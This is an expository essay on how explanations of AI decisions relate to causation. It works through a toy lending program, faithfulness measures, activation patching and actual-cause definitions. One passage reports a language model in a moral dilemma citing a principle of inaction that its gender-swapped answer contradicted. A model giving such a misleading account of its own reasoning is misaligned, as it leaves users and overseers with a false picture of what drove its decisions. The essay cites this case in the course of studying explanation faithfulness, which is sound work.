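# Causal relations in explanations of AI decisions and the order in which the decisions were made

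## What it means for an explanation to match the decision sequence

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of research that tries to explain why an AI system produced a particular output, such as why a bank's program refused a loan or why a language model gave one answer rather than another. Most of its explanations are causal, in that they attribute the output to a factor, a rule or a line of reasoning. Such an explanation can be wrong even when everything it cites is real. It may cite a check that the system ran but that made no difference to the result, or reasons that the system produced only after it had settled on its answer.

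A system's decision sequence consists of the steps by which it turned a particular input into a particular output, and the dependencies between those steps. To match the sequence, an explanation must get certain causal relations right, but it is harder than it seems to say which ones. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about what a cause is, and AI researchers have borrowed several of their definitions. A program small enough to check by hand shows why the choice of definition matters.

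### The two-check lender and its twin

Suppose a lending program records two facts about each applicant. M is 1 if the applicant has missed payments on earlier loans, F is 1 if the applicant's credit file is short, and each is 0 otherwise. The payment check runs first, and its result is R = M. A backup check of the credit file runs second and counts a short file only if R = 0, so its result is B = F × (1 − R). The program refuses the loan if R + B is at least 1.

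Ana has missed payments and a short file, so M = 1 and F = 1. The payment check gives R = 1, so 1 − R = 0 and B = 0. The program refuses her on a total of 1 + 0.

A twin program checks the file first. R is still the result of the payment check and B the result of the file check, but here B = F. The payment check acts only if the file check found nothing, so R = M × (1 − B). For Ana, B = 1 and R = 0. She gets the same refusal, but this time the file check caused it.

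| Applicant | M | F | Two-check lender | Twin | Result in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No problems | 0 | 0 | R = 0, B = 0 | R = 0, B = 0 | Loan granted |
| Missed payments only | 1 | 0 | R = 1, B = 0 | R = 1, B = 0 | Loan refused |
| Short file only | 0 | 1 | R = 0, B = 1 | R = 0, B = 1 | Loan refused |
| Ana | 1 | 1 | R = 1, B = 0 | R = 0, B = 1 | Loan refused |

Suppose the bank writes to Ana that it refused her because she had missed payments. The letter is correct if the bank runs the two-check lender but wrong if it runs the twin, even though she did miss payments and the twin does refuse people for missing them. A letter that cited both problems as grounds for the refusal would probably seem more thorough to her, but it would be wrong for either program.

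Ana cannot find out which program the bank runs by testing it from outside. Both programs refuse an applicant exactly when M or F is 1, so even trying all four kinds of applicant would not distinguish them. A four-row table with no checks in it would also give the same answers. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) uses such lookup tables to make the general point that two systems can agree on every output without sharing any internal organisation.

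The problem also arises beyond toy programs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a network of four noisy units that feed back into one another with a chain in which signals only move forward. The two have identical input–output statistics at the moment of response, and the paper proves that no number of input–output trials at that moment can provide evidence of which is which. Recording a single interior unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

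They built that pair to make a point, so the networks they trained are perhaps better evidence. Thirty networks learned to track whether a string of binary digits contained an odd or an even number of ones, and all reached 100% accuracy. The smallest group of internal units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Counting units is a coarse way to describe a mechanism, but even the count varied between networks that nobody had designed to differ in this way.

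In the lender's case, checking R for one applicant is enough to tell the two programs apart, provided that applicant has both problems. The table shows that R and B take the same values in both programs for everyone else. An auditor who opened up the program but tried it only on people with a single problem still couldn't tell which program it was. One check is enough only because there are just two candidates and their parts are clearly marked. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a search through a trained network for circuits that implement candidate algorithms. The search found many perfect circuits and, for any given circuit, several valid interpretations of what it computes.

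### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation correctly states what caused the system's decision. A plausible explanation is one people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The letter about missed payments is equally plausible from either bank but faithful from only one. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the words a model marks as important with the words human annotators marked, or by asking people what they think of the explanation. Neither method examines how the model reached its output.

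Researchers long defined a "faithful" explanation only as one that accurately represents the model's true reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, found this vague and proposed that a method of explanation is faithful if it accurately describes causal information about how the model reached its decision. They distinguish this from social attribution, the intentions and roles that people read into the steps. One of their cases is a type of network that first assembles a graph of named modules and then runs it. Researchers took the graph to be faithful because it describes the computation exactly, until others objected that a module may not do what its name suggests. In the lender example, this would be a module labelled "payment check" that in fact reads the applicant's postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg attribute the fault to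 the mismatch between the causal chain and what people expect of it, and their experiments with highlighted words rely on the same distinction. This seems a little generous to the explainer, because a bank that writes "the payment check refused you" has used the label to make a false claim about the cause.

The older wording is still in use and still hard to apply. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the lack of any way to observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a stricter definition, in which faithfulness is relative to a stated family of interventions. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value from outside and lets the rest of the system run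 as it normally would. The definition also requires that training prepared the model for such altered states, because otherwise the test may only show how the model behaves in an unfamiliar situation.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from a rival idea: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They showed a second model a question, the first model's answer and a slightly altered question. The second model guessed the answer to the altered question, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

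score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' explanations of their own answers scored between 11% and 37%. The method needs no access to a model's internals, so it works on proprietary systems. It also catches failures. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model chose to swerve into the four men.

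For the lender, however, this test cannot show whether a letter matches the decision sequence. The score depends on the explanation's text, the system's outputs and whoever does the guessing. The two programs have the same outputs, so any given letter earns the same score for both, even if it is true of one and false of the other. The test can also favour the letter that is less informative about the sequence. "The payment check refused you" correctly describes what the two-check lender did to Ana, but a reader might infer from it that the bank would lend to someone with only a short file. "Either problem is enough for a refusal" lets the reader predict every case but doesn't indicate which check acted. Mayne and colleagues measure whether an explanation conveys the system's criteria, which is often what a user wants to know, but they don't test whether it matches the sequence.

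Counterfactual explanations, a popular type in explainable AI, have the same limit. The term usually means the smallest change to an input that would change the output. For Ana, that change is to remove both problems, and it is the same for both programs. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) warns against confusing this type of explanation with a counterfactual in the causal sense, which concerns what would have happened if some actual event had gone differently.

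### Four kinds of order

A computation graph is the network of operations a system performs, with an arrow wherever one operation's result feeds another. In the two-check lender, M feeds R, then R and F feed B, and R and B feed the final sum. A causal chain is a series of events in which each is a cause of the next. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) comes close to equating the two when it describes any machine-learning model as a chain of causally related transformation steps enforced by the model's design, such as the layers of a neural network. But the design only determines where there will be a step, while training determines what the step does, and different steps can arrive at the same intermediate result. Rizzo and colleagues point out that a network could tell zebras from salmon by their stripes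 and gills, or by the savannah and the river behind them. Someone who knows the graph may therefore know rather little about the decision sequence.

When people say that one step came before another, they may mean any of four orders, which differ even in a program as small as the lender.

Clock time is the order in which things happen on the machine. Suppose the credit file sits on a slow server, so the two-check lender requests it early and has F before it opens the payment record. The file then comes first in clock time, but the program still cannot work out B until it has R, and Ana's refusal comes about exactly as before.

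The order in the computation graph follows the arrows, so R comes before B, and B before the sum. Because this order is the same for every applicant, it includes arrows that had no effect in a given case. F feeds B, but when R is 1, the product F × (1 − R) is 0 whatever the value of F. So Ana's short file had no influence along the path of arrows that leads from it to her refusal.

The order of causal dependence concerns the particular case. In *Causal Explanation*, the American philosopher David Lewis treats this dependence as counterfactual, meaning that the second event would not have happened if the first had not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* adds that the two events must be distinct. In Ana's case, the backup's inaction depends on the payment check's result, because with R = 0 the backup would have given B = 1. But the refusal of her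 loan does not depend on her missed payments by this test, although the payment check plainly produced it. If she had missed no payments, the backup would have detected her short file and she would still have been refused.

The order in which an explanation is told can also differ from the order of the decision steps. The bank's letter opens with the refusal and works back to a reason, while a loan officer might begin with the missed payments and end with the refusal. Lewis separates the act of explaining, which takes time and has an audience, from the information it conveys, which has no beginning or end. The order of telling belongs to the act. An account told backwards can be entirely faithful, as long as nobody presents the order of the sentences as the order of the steps. Readers may assume that the two orders match even when nobody says so. Jacovi and Goldberg think people could reasonably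 read various claims into a set of highlighted words, including that the system picked the words before it decided and that it picked them afterwards.

Operations that run in parallel have only a partial order, which ranks some pairs of steps and leaves other pairs unranked. In the two-check lender, no path of arrows leads from M to F or from F to M, so the graph puts neither first. Three listings respect the arrows: F, M, R; M, F, R; and M, R, F, each followed by B and the sum. None of them is the one real order. In a third version of the program, both checks run side by side, with R = M and B = F. This version refuses the same applicants as the other two, and it flags Ana twice, for a total of 2. Its payment check may happen to finish a microsecond earlier. "The payment check caught her first" would then be true by the clock but irrelevant to why she got no loan. A single layer of a neural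 network contains a great many parallel operations, so a numbered list of a network's steps will usually impose more order than the network had.

### Causal history and kinds of cause

In the same essay, Lewis argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. In his example of a car crash, the history includes the icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver, the blind corner and the oncoming car, along with their causes and the causes of those. This structure is nearly a tree, but branches can split as well as join. For example, something in the driver's childhood may have contributed to both the drinking and the neglected tyre. There is no single right way to divide a history into parts. People who argue over whether the tyre or the drink was "the cause" may agree about the history and disagree only about which part matters for their purposes. The events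 in a history are also related in time and place, but Lewis holds that their causal relations make it a causal history.

On this view, an explanation can be very incomplete and still be right. It can name one cause, trace a chain of causes, or give a cross-section of several roughly simultaneous, causally independent events that together produced the outcome. It can also give negative information about what the history does not contain. In Lewis's example, a CIA man was present when a dignitary dropped dead, and calling his presence a coincidence explains it by ruling out a plot. "Your short file played no part" is also negative information, true of the two-check lender and false of its twin. But it would be poor guidance for Ana, who could clear her payment record, apply again and then face the backup check.

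Under the thesis, an explanation must contain no false claims about the causal history of the decision to count as a match. This standard is usable but very easy to meet. Even "We refused you because of something in your records" meets it. Lewis accepts consequences of this kind. He grants that a doctor who attributes a patient's sleep to opium's "dormitive virtue" has conveyed a little information, but denies that all such information is equally valuable.

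Histories also differ in how their events are connected. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of philosophy and psychology for AI researchers, Miller (2018) describes a causal chain as a path of causes in which each cause must occur before its effect. He takes five types of chain from the psychologist Denis Hilton and colleagues. The last column of the table below applies them to the lender.

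| Type of chain | How the events relate | Example in Miller | In the two-check lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The events can swap places in time without changing the outcome | Two people flip coins and win if both land heads | The program fetches the payment record and the credit file in either order |
| Coincidental | The cause produces the effect this time but not in general | A cigarette starts a house fire | A clerk's typing error sets M to 1 for someone who never missed a payment |
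| Unfolding | Each event brings about the next, in general and in this case, and the order is fixed | A switch starts a current, which lights a lamp | Missed payments give R = 1, which leads to refusal |
| Opportunity | The earlier event enables the later one | Someone installs the switch that another person later uses | R = 0 leaves the backup free to act on a short file |
| Pre-emptive | The earlier event stops the later one from producing the effect | A key unlocks the car before the remote lock can | R = 1 keeps the backup from acting on Ana's short file |

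An explainer can name the right events and still get the type of chain wrong. If the bank tells Ana that its program found missed payments, then found a short file and therefore refused her, it presents a pre-emptive chain as an unfolding one. Jacovi and Goldberg focus on unfolding chains but say the other types may matter too. Ana's case suggests that they do, at least for any system with a fallback.

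Lewis meant his thesis to hold whatever causation turns out to be, but which events belong in Ana's history depends on what causation is. Miller divides theories of causation into dependence theories and transference theories. On dependence theories, an effect depends in some way on its cause. The counterfactual version is the simple test above, that the effect would not have happened without the cause. Interventionist theories define a cause by what happens to the effect when someone changes the cause from outside. Miller's one-line version requires that any change to the effect be achievable solely by intervening on the cause, which is too strict as it stands, since most effects can also be changed by intervening on something else. Probabilistic theories require only that the cause make the effect more likely. Transference theories describe causation as a physical process in which one object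 passes energy to another on contact. Miller thinks even these theories involve a counterfactual, because calling a transfer unnatural implies something about what would have happened without it.

These theories have different implications for Ana's case. Under the simple counterfactual test, the missed payments did not cause her refusal, because the backup would have led to it anyway. If a cause only has to make refusal more likely across applicants in general, the missed payments qualify, but so does the short file, which had no effect in her case. A program passes on numbers rather than energy, so anyone applying a transference theory must first decide what counts as passing something on in a computation.

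## Causes as what changes the decision under intervention

Interventionist theories of causation, which start from what experimenters do, hold roughly that X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. The American philosopher James Woodward developed an influential version, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied much of its mathematics. The approach suits AI systems well because a tester can overwrite a single value inside a running program, which is far more control than anyone has over a patient or an economy.

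### What counts as an intervention

Some ways of changing X would give the wrong answer. Air pressure moves the needle of a barometer and also brings storms, so low readings precede storms without causing them. An experimenter who sets the needle at random will find that the link disappears. One who looks up the air pressure first and sets the needle to match will still see storms follow low readings. Drug trials can mislead in another way, since handing someone a pill may help them through the placebo effect even if the drug does nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses these cases to motivate four conditions on an intervention I, which changes X in order to find out whether X causes Y:

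1. I alone determines the value of X, so X no longer responds to its usual causes.
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. I does not itself result from anything that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y at the values they had, except for those on the route that runs from I through X to Y.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether R, the result of the lender's payment check, affects the decision. Overwriting R with 0 while the program runs meets all four conditions. Asking a clerk to correct the payment record violates the second condition if the clerk also removes the note about a short credit file. Overwriting R only for applicants with long credit files violates the third, because the file affects the decision through the backup check.

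These conditions use many causal terms, so they can't reduce causation to something else. The encyclopedia accepts this but denies that the theory is therefore empty. To establish that something is an intervention on X with respect to Y, a tester needs to know some causal facts, but not whether X causes Y.

Woodward distinguishes several kinds of cause. X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X alone changes Y. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on X changes Y while other interventions hold every remaining variable in the set at some fixed value. X is a contributing cause of Y if a path of direct causes leads from X to Y, and some intervention on X changes Y while the variables off that path stay fixed.

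A variable can have a direct effect on a decision but no total effect. Suppose a credit score is Y = 6X − 3Z, where Z = 2X. Raising X by 1 adds 6 points directly and removes 6 through Z, so the score doesn't change. But if a tester holds Z at 0, raising X from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 6. X therefore matters to someone who wants to know how the program arrived at the score, even though someone who only wants a better score can ignore it.

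All three definitions require only that some intervention make a difference in some circumstances. Miller sets a much stronger requirement, that intervening on the cause alone could achieve any change to the effect. Ana would still be refused if M, F, R or B alone changed, so on Miller's wording none of the four would be a cause of the lender's decisions.

### The lender's causal graph

A structural equation states how a variable gets its value from its direct causes. It has a direction, in that the right-hand side determines the left. If D is the decision, with 1 for refusal and 0 for a loan, the two-check lender has three such equations:

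R = M

B = F × (1 − R)

D = 1 if R + B ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

M and F come from outside the program. In Pearl's framework, an intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting R to 0 replaces R = M with R = 0, which removes every arrow pointing into R in the graph. The backup check then gives B = F, and the program refuses anyone with a short file.

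An auditor who can read and overwrite all five variables could work out the graph by applying the direct-cause test to each pair, without seeing the code.

| Possible arrow | Values held fixed | Change | Result | Arrow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M → R | F = 0, B = 0, D = 0 | M from 0 to 1 | R goes from 0 to 1 | Yes |
| R → B | M = 0, F = 1, D = 0 | R from 0 to 1 | B goes from 1 to 0 | Yes |
| F → B | M = 0, R = 0, D = 0 | F from 0 to 1 | B goes from 0 to 1 | Yes |
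| R → D | M = 0, F = 0, B = 0 | R from 0 to 1 | D goes from 0 to 1 | Yes |
| B → D | M = 0, F = 0, R = 0 | B from 0 to 1 | D goes from 0 to 1 | Yes |
| M → D | F, R and B at any values | M from 0 to 1 | D stays the same | No |

One setting where the effect changes is enough to justify an arrow. If the auditor had tested R → B only with F at 0, B would have stayed at 0 and the auditor would have missed the arrow. Ruling out an arrow requires testing every setting. For M → D, there are eight settings, one for each combination of F, R and B. D stays the same in all eight because it depends only on R + B, and the auditor has fixed both. The pairs missing from the table also get no arrow.

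In this graph, missed payments (M) are a contributing cause of refusal, through R, but not a direct cause. They are also a total cause, because changing M alone reverses the decision for anyone whose credit file is long enough.

This verdict depends on which variables the auditor includes. An auditor who doesn't know that R exists, and tests only M, F, B and D, will find that changing M while holding F and B at 0 reverses the decision, so M is a direct cause of D in that model. Woodward accepts that direct causation is relative to a set of variables. M contributes to the decision in both the four-variable model and the five-variable model of the same program, but the bank's statement that missed payments led "directly" to a refusal may be true in the first and false in the second.

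### Direction without a clock

The twin program's graph is the same as the two-check lender's, except that R → B becomes B → R because the twin's payment check waits for the file check. An auditor who reads R in Ana's case can tell the programs apart only if they already know both candidates. Without that knowledge, the auditor can still establish the arrow's direction by intervening.

Pearl writes do(R = 1) for setting R to 1 by intervention, as opposed to observing that it is 1. In both programs, R = 1 always comes with B = 0. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the probabilities are:

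P(B = 1 | R = 1) = 0 in both programs

P(B = 1 | do(R = 1)) = 0 in the two-check lender and ½ in the twin

Forcing R to 1 in the lender turns the backup off. In the twin, B equals F even when R is forced to a different value, and half the applicants have a short file.

The asymmetry arises because intervening on an effect disconnects it from its cause, so the cause stays as it was, while intervening on the cause leaves the connection in place. Overwriting R in the lender can therefore change B, but overwriting B never changes R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* apply the same reasoning to an equation that can be solved for either of two quantities. The cause is the quantity that changes the other when someone intervenes on it.

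The tests above do not refer to clock time. They come out the same if the lender fetches the credit file before the payment record. In the version that runs both checks side by side, overwriting either result does not change the other, so there is no arrow between them, whichever finishes first.

To find the direction of causation, the tester must already know that the overwriting caused the new value of R, and not the reverse. This seems harmless for an auditor editing a program's memory, but it means the test doesn't answer the philosophical question of what causal direction ultimately is.

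### From nodes to arrows in a neural network

When a neural network processes an input, its components compute numbers called activations and pass them on. Activation patching is an intervention on these. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts and three runs:

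1. Run the model on the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and one position in the text with the activation saved there in the first run.

If the third run shifts towards "Paris", the replaced activation was enough to produce that answer in the new context. Researchers repeat the procedure across layers, positions and pairs of prompts. Testing every component this way needs a separate run for each, so they may start with an approximation that takes less compute, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls attribution patching. It estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in an activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation.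 Researchers then run the exact test on the most promising components.

A patch can have no effect even when the patched variable carried the information that led to the decision, as R did in Ana's case. If an auditor takes R = 0 from an applicant with no problems and patches it into Ana's run, the backup detects her short file and the program refuses her anyway. So when a patch has no effect, *PatchLens* concludes too quickly that the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere.

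Path patching can reveal what happened. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) credits it to Wang and colleagues and to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, as a more sophisticated form of activation patching. An ordinary patch sends the new value to every later component that reads it. A path patch sends it to one chosen receiver while the others still get the original value, so it tests an arrow instead of a node. In the lender, both the backup check and the final sum read R, which gives an auditor three possible patches in Ana's run:

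| Experiment on Ana's run | R as the backup reads it | R as the final sum reads it | B | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refused |
| Patch R everywhere | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Refused |
| Patch only R → D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Loan granted |
| Patch only R → B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Refused |

The third row identifies the arrow that carried the refusal. Its test is close to Woodward's test for a direct cause, except that it holds B at the value from Ana's run, whereas Woodward allows any fixed value. The drawback is that a network has many more arrows than nodes to test. A hundred components that could each feed every later one have 4,950 possible arrows between them.

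Patching also has a subtler problem. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and Mueller (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, examined what activation patching estimates, a quantity called the natural indirect effect. For a component Z, a target input x and a source input x′, it is

effect = Y(x, Z(x′)) − Y(x, Z(x))

where Y(x, z) is the model's output on x when Z has the value z. They found that this quantity combines the component's own effect with interaction effects, which reflect how far the component's influence depends on the state of other components. As a made-up example, suppose the output is Z + W + 3ZW. Raising Z from 0 to 1 adds 1 if W is 0 but adds 4 if W is 1. A researcher who happened to use prompts on which W is 1 would attribute all 4 to Z.

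They demonstrated the problem in GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They used a known circuit, a group of components that together perform a task, in this case completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Components whose importance depended on the state of others either did not show up or looked more important than they were. A researcher who ranks components by their individual effects and keeps the top ones may therefore miss mechanisms that appear only when several components change together. The lender with parallel checks is a similar case, because Ana is still refused if only one check is removed.

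Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove that the interaction grows with the distance between the original activation and its replacement, and that it is negligible where the model responds almost linearly between the two. A single circuit in an old, small model is weak evidence of how often the problem matters in current systems. But the derivation concerns the method itself, so it counts against the claim in *Agentic Large Language Models* that patching supports "definitive causal claims". A patch shows the effect of one replacement on one pair of inputs, with the rest of the network in a particular state.

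### States the network never enters by itself

Patching can put a network into a state that no input would produce. The lender's direct-cause tests did the same when they set R to 1 for someone with no missed payments. That was harmless because the lender's equations give a sensible result for either value of R. A trained network will produce some output from any activations, but training shaped its responses only to activations that arose during training. Its response to an unusual combination may therefore reveal little about how it makes ordinary decisions.

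Woodward's theory allows interventions far stranger than these. It may be physically impossible to change the moon's pull on the oceans without also disturbing the tides in some other way. Woodward argues that the moon still counts as a cause of the tides, because we can use Newtonian theory to work out how the tides would respond if only the pull changed. A patched network is an easy case by that standard, since the tester can run it. The dependence found by patching is therefore genuine, but if it appears only in states the network never reaches, it played no part in any of the network's decisions. The definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* excludes such cases by allowing only interventions that training prepared the model for.

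Another response is to choose the replacement value more carefully. Setting an activation to zero or adding random noise is simple, but the result may be unlike anything the network processed in training. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* traces the noise method to Meng and colleagues, who introduced it as causal tracing in 2022.

Replacing the activation with its mean over many inputs removes what was particular to one input and keeps the value at a typical size. But the mean may not be a natural value. In the lender with parallel checks, R and B each average 0.5 across the four kinds of applicant. If an auditor replaces both with their means, the total is 1 and the program refuses even an applicant with no problems. The auditor might wrongly conclude that the program refuses people without using its checks.

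Resampling avoids this by taking the value from a run on another real input, so R is always 0 or 1. Each value can then occur naturally on its own, but the combination might not. Patching only R → B in Ana's run gave R = 1 and B = 1, which never occur together when the two-check lender runs without intervention.

Researchers can refine the intervention further by taking the replacement value from a natural counterfactual input, meaning a realistic input that differs from the original only in the respect under test. The prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum roughly fit this description. With such an input, most of the network's other activations should be similar in both runs. If the replaced activation also changes only slightly, the interaction effects that Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe should be smaller.

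The patched run is still a mixture of two runs. A tester could avoid mixtures by changing only the input, but then every later activation can change, and the tester can't tell which ones mattered. Isolating one step means disconnecting it from its usual causes, as the first condition on interventions requires, so some unnaturalness is unavoidable. A result deserves more trust if it holds under several kinds of replacement.

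### Explanations that answer what-if questions

Woodward also defines explanation in terms of interventions. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, applies Woodward's three criteria to AI systems. First, the explanation must give the facts of the case and an approximately accurate generalisation. Second, the generalisation must imply the actual outcome when an intervention sets the cause to its actual value. Third, it must correctly describe a different outcome under at least one intervention that sets the cause to another value. In Watson's example, a model diagnoses a patient with a rare disease. If the model doesn't give that diagnosis to an otherwise identical patient with a lower heart rate, Watson thinks we may conclude that heart rate was causally responsible for the prediction.

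An explanation must include a generalisation, which rules out some popular formats. A lone counterfactual, such as "we would have lent to you if you had had neither problem", leaves Ana to guess the rule behind it. A complete list of refused applicants predicts every decision but does not indicate what the program responds to. A rule that covers both Ana's case and a case with a different result avoids both faults.

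On this view, an explanation is deeper if it lets us answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. It should be accurate, cover a broad range of cases, and describe the cause at a suitable level. Suppose Ana missed her March payment. "You missed your March payment" is too narrow, since missing April's would have had the same effect. "You missed payments" covers both. "You missed payments or had a short file" covers still more cases, but given the missed payments, having a short file makes no difference to her result. If we prefer general causes without irrelevant additions, we would therefore choose "you missed payments".

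The same rule would also select "you had a short file", because given the short file, the missed payments make no difference to the result either. If the explanation uses only inputs and outputs, depth gives no basis for choosing between these two letters, even though the first is true of the two-check lender and the second is true of its twin.

Favouring breadth can mean favouring the less informative letter, as the prediction test of Mayne and colleagues did. If a generalisation is deeper when it applies to more systems, "either problem is enough for a refusal" does very well, because it holds for the lender, the twin, the parallel version and a lookup table. The decision sequence only comes in when someone asks about the program's interior, for instance what B would have been if R had been 0. The three structural equations give the answer. Woodward's definition permits explanations that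 cover the interior but doesn't require them.

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, would not see this as a defect. Yao distinguishes explanations by the point at which they let someone intervene. Diagnostic explanations expose a model's inner mechanisms, and explications make its output understandable. Expectation-explanations provide stable generalisations about its behaviour, and role-explanations justify using it in a particular social setting. "Either problem is enough" is a good expectation-explanation and a poor diagnostic one. That seems right, as long as nobody offers an expectation-explanation to someone who has asked for a diagnostic one.

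### Explainability as causality in disguise

Karimi (2026) takes the opposite view to Yao's pluralism. In *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, he argues that explanations have a ground truth, which is the causal model that governs the system. Researchers often blame their disagreements about explanations on the lack of any ground truth.

The argument concerns six questions: what explains the distribution of the data, what factors generate it, how the AI model turns inputs into outputs, how its internal mechanisms work, why it made a specific decision, and why the decision would have differed for another input. Karimi offers two theorems: access to the true structural causal model is sufficient for accurate and complete answers to all six questions, and it is necessary, because any other causal model gets at least one wrong.

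The sufficiency theorem follows almost immediately from Karimi's definition of an accurate and complete answer as one that exactly matches what the true causal model predicts. He denies that this is a tautology and compares the true model to the Bayes optimal classifier, a theoretical best predictor that researchers approximate but rarely have. The comparison is a fair defence of having an ideal to aim at, but the theorem gives no independent reason for choosing this ideal, because this ideal is already part of the definition.

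The necessity theorem assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions. The lender and its twin give the same answers to every question about inputs and outputs. They differ only on the question about internal mechanisms, and only if a complete answer must include what happens when someone overwrites R or B. But then answering the question means giving the whole causal model, so it is unsurprising that nothing less is enough. The theorem also applies only to someone who wants all six answers. Ana wants one, and an auditor can give it to her without knowing why people miss payments.

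It also matters which system the "true model" describes. The sufficiency theorem refers to the true model of the process that generated the data, but its proof traces inputs through hidden layers, which the AI model has and the process that generates people's payment records does not. Elsewhere Karimi handles this better, using a causal model of the world for questions about the environment and a causal model of the AI system for questions about its internal architecture.

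Watson describes the same ambiguity and gives a medical example. A neural network for assessing pneumonia patients assigned a low risk of death to those with a history of asthma. Doctors had been sending such patients straight to intensive care, and the extra attention lowered their death rate. Asthma therefore lowered the risk the network predicted, even though it doesn't protect people with pneumonia. Likewise, a bank might have a perfect causal model of who repays loans and still not know which check led it to refuse Ana a loan.

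Even a single program may have more than one true model. Karimi concedes that there is no universally correct way to divide a system into variables, which fits badly with his premise of a unique true model. For example, leaving R out of the lender's graph made missed payments a direct cause, even though the program hadn't changed.

A more modest version of the thesis still holds. Asking how a system reached a decision means asking what would have changed under interventions on its parts, and a correlation between those parts can't answer that. For AI systems, the causal model is also unusually accessible. Karimi describes mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, as exact causal discovery on a computation graph. But such a graph can have billions of nodes, which someone must group into variables that people can understand. The lender's code already identifies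 R and B, whereas researchers studying a language model have to decide what the variables are before they can test whether one causes another.

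## Backup causes, redundant causes and chains that do not carry through

On the simple counterfactual test, neither the payment check nor Ana's missed payments caused her refusal, because the backup check would have led to it anyway. Her short file didn't cause it either, because R stays at 1 without it. So on this test, no fact about Ana caused the refusal, which can't be right.

Philosophers call this preemption. One cause produces the outcome, and a backup that would otherwise have produced it does not act. In overdetermination, two or more causes act together, and each would have been enough alone. Ana's refusal is a case of preemption in the two-check lender and its twin, and of overdetermination in the version that runs both checks side by side. An explanation that matches the decision sequence must distinguish preemption from overdetermination. A tester can tell them apart by intervening,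 but only if the tester knows what to hold fixed.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition of an actual cause

An actual cause is something that brought about the outcome in a particular case, as opposed to something that can bring it about in general. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined the idea in terms of structural equations and have revised the definition several times. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, set out the version that Halpern published in 2015, known as the modified definition. A set of variables X with the values x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

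1. In this case X really had the values x, and the outcome really occurred.
2. For some other values x′ and some set W of other variables, the outcome would not have occurred if someone had set X to x′ while holding everything in W at its actual value.
3. No smaller part of X meets conditions 1 and 2 by itself.

W may be empty, in which case condition 2 is the simple counterfactual test. Otherwise, holding W fixed stops a backup from hiding the effect of the change. Without the requirement that W stay at its actual value, a tester could hold R at 0, which is not its value in Ana's run. Removing her short file would then get her the loan, and the file would count as a cause.

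For Ana, M = 1, F = 1, R = 1 and B = 0. If M were set to 0 and B held at its actual value of 0, the payment check would give R = 0, the total would be 0 and the program would grant the loan. M = 1 is therefore an actual cause of her refusal, and so is R = 1, by the same reasoning. If F were set to 0 instead, R would still be 1, and holding M, R or B at its actual value would not lower the total, so her short file is not a cause. Pairing it with M does not make it one, because M = 1 is a cause alone and condition 3 therefore rejects the pair.

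The twin gives the opposite result. Setting F to 0 while holding R at its actual value of 0 gets Ana the loan, so her short file is the cause. With parallel checks, neither problem passes the test alone, because the other check flags her whatever the tester holds fixed. Setting both M and F to 0 gets her the loan, so the two problems form a single joint cause. The modified definition distinguishes the three programs for the right reasons, but it doesn't allow the description some people would prefer, that each problem caused the refusal independently.

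It does so by using a state that the two-check lender never enters on its own. When M is 0 and F is 1, the lender's equation would set B to 1, but the test holds B at 0. Applied to R, the test amounts to the path patch that changed only the input to the final sum, so using it in a trained network calls for the same caution about unnatural states.

### Verdicts without the checks

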